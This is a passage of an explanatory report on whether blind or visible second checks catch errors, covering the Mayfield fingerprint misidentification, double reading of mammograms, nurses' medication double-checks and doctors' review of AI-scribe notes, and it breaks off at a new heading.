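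When checking AI-drafted records, having different information probably matters more than having a different reader. The nurses in the March 2026 trial could check a dose against other information. To do the same, a second doctor would need the recording of the visit, or could ask the patient to read the summary of what they reported.

None of these experiments tests the procedure in Article 14(5) of the AI Act. Dowsett and Burton's pairs discussed the faces, White and colleagues' passport staff and Howard and colleagues' volunteers judged alone, and the nurses were not looking at faces. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates from a database of more than ten million images. When the person they were looking for wasn't in the list, the study's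 180 participants made fewer false identifications if they saw many faces on one screen than if they saw one or four at a time. The participants were untrained and worked alone, so the study doesn't show how serving officers perform or what a second officer adds.

A police force could learn a lot about its own checkers without waiting for such a study, by testing them on simulated searches. White and colleagues recommend selecting staff this way because accuracy varies so much between people and is so weakly related to experience. Without such a test, two officers who would each score 20% could satisfy the Act's rule as easily as two who would each score 85%.

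## Blind verification compared with review of a visible first decision

An organisation that uses two checkers has to decide whether the second may see the first's conclusion. In blind verification, the second checker repeats the whole task from the same material and records a conclusion before anyone compares the two. In a visible second review, the second checker starts from the first conclusion, often with the reasons for it, and looks for mistakes.

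A blind check takes longer because the second person repeats all the work. It also produces more disagreements, so it needs a rule for settling them. The organisation might bring in a third person to judge the case afresh. It might ask the two checkers to discuss it, which lets each point out what the other overlooked, but also lets a confident person talk a hesitant one into a mistake. Or it might let a more senior person decide. If that person is one of the two checkers, the final decision will be right only when the senior checker is right, unless the junior checker can change the senior's mind.

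Disagreeing is harder in a visible review because the second person has to contradict a colleague, whereas a blind checker doesn't know whether they are disagreeing with anyone. Researchers have studied the difference in real fingerprint examination and breast cancer screening.

### How fingerprint examiners verify a match

A fingerprint from a crime scene, called a *latent print*, is usually partial and smudged. Examiners compare it with a *known print*, taken from an identified person under controlled conditions. American laboratories use a method called ACE-V, after its four steps. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes the FBI's version. In the *analysis*, the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to be useful. In the *comparison*, the examiner sets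 it beside a known print and looks at where ridges end or split, and how many ridges lie between these points. In the *evaluation*, the examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints, that different fingers did, or that the evidence is inconclusive. In the *verification*, another examiner repeats the examination.

In 2004 the FBI laboratory verified only identifications, so verifiers always knew what the first examiner had found. They also knew who that examiner was, and examiners could choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal. The laboratory could therefore have reported a match as confirmed after one of its examiners had rejected it.

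### The misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image of it. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes what followed. An FBI examiner named Green searched a database of prints from more than 47 million people, and the software returned a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March the laboratory identified the print as Mayfield's. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match, and Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, reviewed it and agreed.

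The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the laboratory told FBI investigators that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, meaning someone who may have evidence about a crime. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, also agreed with the FBI. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went free the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI apologised.

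Four experienced people made the same mistake, but not independently. Massey knew that Green had already identified Mayfield, and Wieners knew that both Green and Massey had. Moses knew the FBI's conclusion. Only Green examined the print before anyone else had matched it to Mayfield, and Green knew that the software had proposed Mayfield as a match.

How much this knowledge mattered is disputed. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners told investigators that high regard for Green and Massey had biased the review, which was not a complete examination. But policy did not require Wieners to verify the match, and Massey, the formal verifier, declined to be interviewed and had left no notes.

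The chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. It noted that Massey had insisted on waiting for Mayfield's original inked prints, did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and had a reputation among colleagues for independence. It also gave weight to the agreement of Moses, an outsider with no reason to defer to the FBI's staff. His agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests, because he already knew the FBI's answer and later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

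The prints were also unusually alike. Green had charted 15 matching features, and ten of them were roughly consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. Published accounts of lookalike prints had shown at most eight or nine such features. A blind verifier might therefore have made the same mistake. Searching a huge database makes such coincidences much more likely, as it does with faces. Ken Smith, a member of the outside panel, had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and said that all but one came from computer searches.

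The other five of Green's 15 features did not exist in the latent print. Green had not marked any of them before the search. Green seems to have noticed them in Mayfield's known print and then read them into blurred parts of the latent print, which the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. A reviewer who starts from a chart of 15 matching features can easily repeat this error, because the chart shows where to look.

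The strongest evidence against the old procedure comes from other cases. Wieners had run the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, and they may have settled some disagreements without telling Wieners. But the next studies show that examiners who work separately disagree far more often.

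### What a blind second examiner would catch

A 2011 study tested 169 American fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. They wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the non-matching pairs they considered good enough for an identification, but wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared. In a follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) asked 72 of these examiners to judge 25 of the same pairs again about seven months later, and also calculated how often a different examiner would reach the same conclusion.

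When an examiner identified a match and rated the comparison as difficult, another examiner made the same identification only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for easier comparisons. Most examiners who did not make the same identification judged the evidence inconclusive rather than excluding the match. The test used deliberately hard prints, so agreement would be higher in ordinary casework, but thousands of truly independent verifications would probably still produce some disputes.

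Blind verification looks valuable for catching wrong exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner working independently would catch 81% of them, while the original examiner would catch 70% by looking again months later. If a second examiner checked every exclusion blind, both examiners would wrongly exclude 1.7% of matching pairs, compared with 8.8% for a single examiner in this group. If their mistakes were fully independent, the figure would be 0.8%. The difference between 1.7% and 0.8% implies a correlation of only about 0.11 between examiners' misses, far below the roughly 0.5 in the nursing trial.

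Many laboratories verify only identifications, so they don't check the conclusions that are most often wrong. The policy is still defensible, because a wrong identification can put an innocent person in prison. Examiners in the test made six wrong identifications. Other examiners compared the same six pairs a total of 143 times without repeating any of the errors. The non-matching pairs came from searches of the FBI's database, so they included close lookalikes. These results are good evidence that a blind verifier would stop most wrong identifications, and they make it more plausible that knowing the first answer contributed to the Mayfield error. But six errors is a small sample, and the features of Daoud's and Mayfield's prints were more alike than any others on record.

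The FBI's database has grown since then, and a bigger database should contain closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested examiners on pairs from the FBI's newer search system. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, the 156 examiners, each with 100 pairs, wrongly identified 0.2% of non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching ones. Database growth therefore doesn't seem to have made wrong identifications common. One examiner made most of them, and a second person helps most in such cases because almost anyone else would have disagreed.

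### What happens when verifiers see a conclusion

None of these tests showed examiners a colleague's answer. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) reports an experiment that did, using three groups of fingerprint specialists. A control group saw only the prints. A second group also read a short report that suggested a conclusion. A third group heard a conclusion from an internationally known expert, who pretended that the case was his own. Specialists who received a conclusion gave fewer definite answers than the control group and made fewer errors. Novices in a similar experiment were more easily swayed, and tended to make mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

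Seeing an earlier conclusion can therefore make experts more cautious rather than lead them to rubber-stamp it. It is less clear whether this happens in a working laboratory. People in an experiment have reason to suspect a trick, while an FBI verifier in 2004 might have seen hundreds of correct identifications in a row and learned that the first examiner was almost always right.

Evidence from casework suggests the opposite. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* summarises a European study of firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets. The odds that the second examiner would disagree with the first were five times as high when the second was blind to the first decision. For example, if reviewers who saw the first decision disagreed in 5% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21%. The effect was larger when the first examiner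 had higher professional status.

Nobody knows the right answer in real cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught an error. Some may have been unnecessary doubts about a correct conclusion. But the disagreements do show that agreement from a reviewer who has seen the first decision is much weaker evidence than agreement from a blind one. The article goes further and calls non-blind verification worse than ineffective, because it gives the false impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. That is a fair criticism of how laboratories present such agreement to a court, but the Spanish police showed that visible review can work. They knew that the FBI had identified Mayfield, had Green's chart of the 15 features, and still rejected the match. They also worked for a different organisation, which probably made it easier to disagree.

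### The order of a machine's candidates

The order in which software lists candidates can sway an examiner, even if the software doesn't name a match. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) studied 23 fingerprint examiners during their ordinary work, using 3,680 lists of 15 candidates from automated searches. They varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to miss it when it was lower down. Their wrong identifications were more often of prints near the top, even when the right print was further down the same list.

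Automation bias limits what blind verification can achieve, because two experts who receive the same ranked list will look hardest at the same few candidates. Besides hiding the scores, a laboratory could shuffle the candidates before anyone sees them. Examiners could then no longer save time by starting with the most likely candidates, and would have to look carefully at all of them. Shuffling the list differently for each checker would also make them less likely to both be tired when they reach the same candidate, but it wouldn't help if the software had left the right person off the list or put a very close lookalike on it.

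### Double reading of mammograms

In most European breast screening programmes, two specialist readers separately examine each woman's X-ray images. Either can propose a *recall*, which means inviting the woman back for further tests. The second reader can find cancers that even a skilled first reader misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in the southern Netherlands, adding a second reader who could not see the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. This amounts to between seven and eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

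*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and visible second reading in the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for about a third of the women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, seeing that decision made the second reader more likely to agree (74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% when blind). When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see that decision.

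When two readers at an English centre disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, a step called arbitration. If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is usually no disagreement to arbitrate, and the woman comes back for tests she didn't need. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blind and 4.16% when they weren't, or about 200 fewer recalls per 100,000 women with blind reading. They found cancer in 0.88% of women with blind reading and 0.86% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

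These centres were not randomly assigned to a design, and those that used blind reading may simply have had better readers. Their first readers also recalled fewer women, although first readers have no earlier decision to see under either design. But the result was similar at six centres that used both designs, which makes it less likely that differences between centres fully explain it.

Cooper and colleagues also summarise Dutch research in which the effect of blinding depended on what happened after a disagreement. The table gives *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings count as missed. The programmes differ in other ways, so only the two rows within each setting are comparable.

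| How the programme settles disagreements | Second reader | Sensitivity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: recall if either reader asks for it | Blind | 83.1% | 3.3% |
| | Sees first decision | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| Netherlands: a third reader decides (researchers simulated this step later) | Blind | 76.0% | 2.2% |
| | Sees first decision | 72.7% | 2.3% |
| England: a third reader or group decides | Blind | 82.4% | 4.0% |
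| | Sees first decision | 82.6% | 4.2% |

When either reader could trigger a recall, blinding led to more cancers being found but also to more false alarms. With a third reader, it slightly reduced recalls. The English data show no gain in sensitivity, and the Dutch gain under arbitration was too uncertain to rely on. Blinding by itself only reveals disagreements, so an organisation that blinds its second checker and then lets the senior person decide every dispute may gain very little.

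### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

AI can now reduce the number of human readers. A Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned half of its roughly 106,000 women to the standard two readers. For the other half, software estimated the cancer risk in each scan, sent most scans to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the design.

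The full results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, and there was no increase in false alarms with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in readings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

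These results seriously challenge the idea that a second check must be blind and human. The radiologists could see the software's assessment, so they were not independent of it, and most scans had only one human reader. A radiologist using the software still did at least as well as two radiologists, probably because the software detected cancers that people overlook. Even if its marks sometimes misled a radiologist, the extra cancers it found more than made up for that.

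The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show how well a single radiologist would do without the software's marks, or whether hiding the software's score until the radiologist had decided would improve results further. It also depended on software that researchers had tested on a task with checkable answers, because a biopsy eventually confirms most cancers and follow-up reveals many of those that readers missed. A hospital with an AI scribe usually has no record of how often the scribe's drafts are wrong. The Swedish design also would not satisfy the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches.

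### Why two people who see the AI's answer are not independent

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a person judging the same question separately is also right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right about 98.8% of the time. If the person instead accepts whatever the software produces, the answer is still right only 90% of the time. A second reviewer who sees both answers and assumes they are independent will believe the chance of error is about 1%, when it is actually 10%.

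Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes, but a signature doesn't show where. The same problem arises if two people each see the software's answer and never speak to each other. Based on the figures from Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, two checkers would both accept 6.3% of false matches if both saw a "same person" label, 4.8% if only one did, and 3.6% if neither did. Hiding the software's answer from one checker would therefore bring more than half the benefit of hiding it from both.

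### Recording a judgement before seeing the answer

People can protect their own judgement by writing it down before they look at anybody else's. The FBI now requires fingerprint examiners to finish their analysis of a latent print and mark its features on a photograph before they look at any known print. They mark any further features they notice during the comparison on a separate photograph. Under this rule, the five features that Green found only after seeing Mayfield's prints would have stood out as late additions. The laboratory's training materials warn examiners to treat such additions with caution, but its procedures don't require examiners to give them less weight.

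The main drawback is the extra time required. In the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General warned that the new documentation would require many more staff or fewer cases, and that managers could not fairly compare examiners' output with earlier figures. Recording everything seemed especially wasteful for database searches, which often identify nobody. The Inspector General suggested that examiners could look quickly at the candidates first and complete the record only if one looked promising. This would save a lot of work, but the examiner would have seen the candidate before completing the record. The laboratory made no exception for searches.

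Before opening the draft, a doctor with an AI scribe could type the patient's main symptoms and any drugs the doctor had started, stopped or changed. At 30 seconds a note, this would take ten minutes a day for a doctor who signs 20 notes. The software could then compare this list with its draft and ask the doctor about any difference, such as a symptom the draft left out.

The method has drawbacks beyond the time it takes. People may defend an answer they have already committed to, even when the software's is better, so judging first could make the final result worse on tasks where the software is much more accurate than people. Busy staff may learn to type "no changes" to get to the draft. The order holds only if the system enforces it. In English breast screening, the software shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, but according to *Service and clinical impacts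 of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers in the UK can choose to unblind themselves. A hospital would have to lock the draft until the doctor had answered, and keep the answers so that someone could later check whether they were more than a formality.

### When a visible review is the better choice

Blind verification works only when two careful people should arrive at the same answer. Two examiners should agree on whether a pair of prints matches, and two nurses should agree on a dose. But two lawyers who research the same brief separately will cite different cases, and comparing their lists would not reveal whether any of the cases is invented. A colleague who sees the brief can look the cases up. Engineering designs, audit judgements and most clinical notes also vary between careful people. For these, an organisation can at best use blind verification for the parts that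 have a definite answer, for example by having a nurse list the patient's drugs from the recording of the consultation before seeing the draft note.

A visible reviewer also gets the first person's reasons and can challenge them. In the Mayfield case, Green and colleagues had explained away many small differences between the prints. Each explanation was plausible on its own, but the Inspector General concluded that there were too many. A visible reviewer with a written record could count these explanations, which a blind verifier would never see. Massey had no such record to read in 2004 because the FBI did not require examiners to document the differences they had discounted.

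Many errors are simple slips, such as a note in the wrong patient's file or a misplaced decimal point. A reviewer rarely needs to work independently to recognise one, so a quick review of the first decision may catch nearly as many slips as a full second examination, in much less time. This kind of review is much less suited to judgement calls on ambiguous evidence, where seeing the first answer can change how the second person interprets the evidence.

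Full blinding can also be impractical. Dutch breast screening used visible second readings while it still worked with film, and *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes full blinding as too complex for daily practice. Digital images removed that difficulty. The FBI's reviewers had wanted verifiers to receive decoy prints alongside real ones so that verifiers could never assume a match, but staff found convincing decoys difficult and slow to create.

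The laboratory adopted both designs. An examiner who sees the first conclusion still verifies every identification, but must now work from unmarked photographs and document their own examination. If the laboratory has matched only one print in a case to a person, a second verifier also examines that print blind. Supervisors choose this verifier from a different team. They sometimes also send out exclusions and inconclusive results for blind checks, so that a request no longer implies a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first conclusion.

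If the examiners disagree, they exchange notes and discuss the case. Managers or a scientific board settle any disagreement that remains. The Inspector General had worried that one examiner would talk another into agreement during these discussions, and would have preferred to start again with new examiners. Instead, the laboratory now records every dispute in the case file, including informal ones, and sends any identification upheld after a dispute to another blind verifier. By 2011, every examiner the Inspector General interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements.

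## Observation in hospitals: medication double-checks and signed AI notes

The FBI laboratory can arrange a blind check because a fingerprint can wait while a supervisor finds an examiner on another team. But a nurse who needs a dose checked has to find a colleague on the same ward, who is probably busy, while the patient waits. In 2016, researchers studied how nurses in a Sydney children's hospital handled this, observing 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

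Trained observers shadowed the nurses without looking at the patients' charts and recorded each drug, its dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observers' record with the chart to find errors.

### How the nurses followed the rule

The hospital required two nurses to check most drugs independently. Its policy set out each nurse's role in a flow chart and prohibited them from sharing details of the drug before or during the check. Two nurses completed the check for 93.5% of the 3,563 doses the rule covered, but they worked independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. Almost all the other checks were primed, meaning one nurse told the other something that could sway them, such as the name of the drug.

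| Rule for the drug | Who checked | Doses | Doses with at least one error | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | Two nurses | 3,332 | 40.5% | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| | One nurse, or an incomplete double-check | 231 | 42.4% | |
| Double-check optional | Two nurses | 416 | 26.2% | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| | One nurse, or an incomplete double-check | 1,161 | 33.7% | |

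The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with two nurses to the odds with one, after adjusting for 13 features of the patient, the nurse and the situation. A ratio below 1 means an error was less likely with two nurses. The error rates look alarming because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. About 11% of the doses that two nurses checked under the rule had an error that could have caused moderate or serious harm.

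Required double-checks made no significant difference to errors or their potential severity, but they may still have had an effect. The estimate is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses. If one nurse makes an error in 42% of doses, the interval is compatible with a second nurse reducing that to about 32% or raising it to about 47%. Nurses also chose which checks to skip, perhaps because a dose looked simple or the ward was busy. The 36 doses that had truly independent checks are too few to show whether such checks work.

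The time these checks take is clearer. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a second nurse. The researchers estimated that the whole hospital used 133 nurse-hours a day this way.

### The checks that nurses chose to make

For lower-risk drugs such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the hospital let nurses decide whether to get a second check. They asked for one on 416 of these 1,577 doses, and those doses had significantly fewer errors, mostly because fewer were the wrong amount. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if checking caused the improvement, nearly all of the benefit came from checks that were not independent.

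The improvement may instead reflect who asked for a check and when. Nurses were more likely to ask if they had less than two years' experience, were not multitasking, were working in the evening or were using paper charts. A nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to measure a dose carefully. The researchers adjusted for experience, multitasking and time of day, but could not adjust for how conscientious a nurse was or how rushed the nurse felt at the time.

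Selection could also make double-checking look less effective than it is. If nurses ask for help with the doses they find confusing, the double-checked doses were harder to begin with, and the second nurse helped more than the figures reflect. A nurse with a specific doubt also gives the colleague something definite to look for, unlike a nurse who needs a routine second signature.

The study gives some support to letting nurses decide when to double-check, but it doesn't establish that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones fail. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the effects differ. The difference between the odds ratios of 0.89 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance, and both are compatible with double-checking reducing the odds of an error by about a fifth.

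Another possible explanation is that the rule was too broad. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), a commentary on the study, notes that few hospitals require a second nurse for as many as 69% of doses, and that doing so probably makes the check perfunctory. It recommends a few truly independent checks, for dangerous drugs and calculations. That policy is sensible, but the Sydney data can't show whether it works, because nurses there rarely checked anything independently.

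### Why the second check is rarely independent

Vague instructions are part of the problem in England. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed the policies of 82 NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. Of these, 63% required the two checks to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do such a check or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer described nurses asking "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Only 4% of the 48 officers who responded to a survey thought practice always followed policy.

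Clearer wording is unlikely to be enough, though, because the Sydney policy was detailed and nurses still shared information. Westbrook, who led the Sydney research, reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that nurses in a later simulation trial overwhelmingly thought independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. Electronic records seem to add to the difficulty, since Sydney nurses were less likely to complete a required double-check on the electronic system, where both nurses have to log in, than on paper.

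A second nurse may also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. All 82 English policies require two people for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly because a witness makes theft harder. Halligan and colleagues also cite research in which nurses found a colleague's check reassuring because it eased the burden of responsibility, though this reassurance doesn't help the patient if neither nurse did the check properly.

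In Sydney, a computer log would show two nurses for more than 90% of the required checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. The log that the EU's AI Act may accept as proof of two-person verification has the same limitation.

### A hospital that dropped the second check

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan had run at least four projects to get nurses to follow its double-checking rule, but error rates did not change appreciably. After an error in its intensive care unit in 2019, the hospital questioned whether the rule was a good idea. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how the hospital's computer system enforced the rule. When a nurse scanned a drug covered by the rule, the computer locked until a second nurse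 signed. Finding a second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and once took 32.

The lock guaranteed a second signature, and software that withheld a face match until two people had confirmed it would do the same. The lock also gave both nurses a reason to hurry. The unit switched to single checks for most of the listed drugs, though not for chemotherapy or intravenous nutrition, and nurses could still ask a colleague for help.

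In the first year the error rate for the affected drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. A longer comparison covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) reports that there was no significant difference in medication errors, length of stay or deaths. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94 minutes. By the end, 94% of nurses favoured single checks, up from 59%.

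These results are encouraging, but they depend on errors that staff reported. A second nurse can witness errors as well as check for them, so removing that nurse could reduce reports even if errors became more common. The hospital also compared periods before and after the change, without a similar unit that kept the old rule, and deaths are too rare and have too many causes to reveal a modest rise in drug errors. Still, the hospital saw no obvious harm in more than three years of records.

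Software may have made a second nurse's check less necessary. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that computers now calculate the doses and that barcode scanning does much of the second nurse's former work by confirming that the drug and the patient match the order. Neither detects an error in the order itself. In one example from Patient Safety Solutions, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the barcode system confirmed that the patient, drug and dose matched the order. The nurse gave the injection, then began to doubt the amount, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose.

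Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the evidence available before the Sydney and Michigan results appeared. They found 13 studies, three of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking is ineffective.

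### The English programme to test removal

To settle the question, a five-year English research programme that began in January 2025 plans to design a safe single check, test it on a few wards, and then run a *cluster waitlist trial*, in which whole groups of staff change their practice while others wait their turn (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). The programme is now at the second stage. The trial registry ISRCTN (2026) lists a feasibility study in six services across three trusts from September 2026 to April 2028, which has no results yet.

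Under the *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), hospitals will change their electronic systems so that nurses no longer need a second signature for the chosen drugs. New and temporary staff can use a "supported" check, in which a nurse prepares the drug alone but asks a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This turns the voluntary check from Sydney into policy. Managers will also have to commit to not blaming nurses for incidents that happen during single checking.

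That commitment matters because a second signature means two people share the blame for an error. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues expect some staff to be more anxious about losing the second check, including newly qualified nurses, nurses who trained abroad, and nurses from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents. A hospital could therefore find that the check prevents no errors and still have trouble persuading nurses to give it up.

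The programme avoids the main weakness of the Michigan comparison, which relied on staff reporting their own mistakes. Research nurses will watch doses being given and compare them with the patients' records. But the feasibility study is meant to test the method, and it will observe at most 1,080 doses with no control group.

The later trial will need to show that single checks are not meaningfully worse than double checks, so researchers must decide in advance how large a rise in errors they would accept. If 10% of doses contain an error and they would accept no more than 12%, they would need to observe roughly 3,500 doses in each group. In practice they would need more, because errors tend to cluster within wards.

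### What wards and simulations can each show

A simulation can measure how often double-checks miss errors, but it can't show that nurses in practice share information in almost every check, or that one might spend half an hour looking for the other.

Trials and hospital observation together give a better idea of a rule's effect than either alone. In the simulation trial *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), an independent second check helped experienced nurses catch more errors but did not help newer ones. Even if it helped every nurse, a ward that independently checked only one dose in 100 and gained nothing from primed checks would get about a hundredth of the benefit. A trial that enforces a procedure measures what a rule could achieve, but hospitals usually get something closer to what was observed in Sydney.

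One weakness of observation is that nurses may follow the rules more carefully when watched. The Sydney observers spent months on the wards, which probably reduced this effect. The finding on independence is more striking because nurses shared information even with an observer beside them.

### Errors in AI-drafted notes

A doctor reading an AI draft is in much the same position as the nurse asked to check "this morphine", because the draft suggests the answer before the doctor has thought about it. An ambient scribe transcribes the recording of a visit, and a language model then writes a note from the transcript. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of this technology, a scribe drafts a note on a 15-minute visit in about a minute, and most products in one comparison required the clinician to paste the draft into the patient's record.

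Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis health system. The 31 doctors who volunteered used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these, invented information in 11.5%, and material in 9.3% that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person.

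The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error posed a serious risk. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

These figures describe drafts, not signed notes. The doctors assessed drafts from their own visits, so the count includes only errors that the future signer noticed. A doctor who overlooked a missing symptom would have rated the draft as complete. The 5.3% could therefore understate the problem, and it doesn't measure how often doctors miss errors. Volunteers filling in a survey about errors are also likely to read more carefully than doctors on an ordinary day.

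In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in AI-written notes without relying on signers to find them. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one against the transcript. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. An independent clinician checked 12 of the surviving errors and agreed with all of them.

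Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one case, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described an examination of the rash. A doctor who read that section should notice the mistake, so finding it in a signed note would be good evidence that nobody had read the section.

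An AI scribe's measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes again with the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction, and the model accepted 79% of the possible errors as real instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. If a hospital's scribe has a different error rate from a published one, the difference may mostly reflect different definitions of an error.

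### What editing reveals about checking

The California team also obtained the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A careful doctor changes nothing in a draft that is already right, so the 14.9% of notes signed without edits can't be read as the share signed without checking. In the separate set of 356 drafts, the doctors had no concerns about 68%. If that set was typical, far more notes needed no correction than went unedited. Editing doesn't prove a thorough check either, since a doctor may fix a drug dose in the plan and miss an invented symptom three lines above it.

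Heavy editing may mean only that the scribe doesn't suit the specialty. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, compared with 8% for family doctors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 visits and found that clinicians most often edited orders for tests and procedures (40%), symptoms (30%) and prescriptions (27%), and edited style much less often (7%). Many of the edits corrected facts, which is better evidence of checking than a count of changed words, because clinicians have to read a prescription to correct it.

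The California figures don't show whether the serious errors reached patients' records, because the researchers did not link the assessments to the editing data. If doctors were equally likely to leave drafts unedited with or without a serious error, about 0.8% of notes, or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. If doctors read every draft, the figure could be close to zero. It could also be higher than 0.8%, because a doctor may edit a note without correcting the error.

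Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes doctors edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that their vigilance is changing. This is easy and worth doing, but if a doctor's share of unedited notes rises from 10% to 30% after a software update, the drafts may have improved or the doctor may have stopped reading them. Comparing a few of the unedited notes with their recordings would show which.

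### Following errors past the signature

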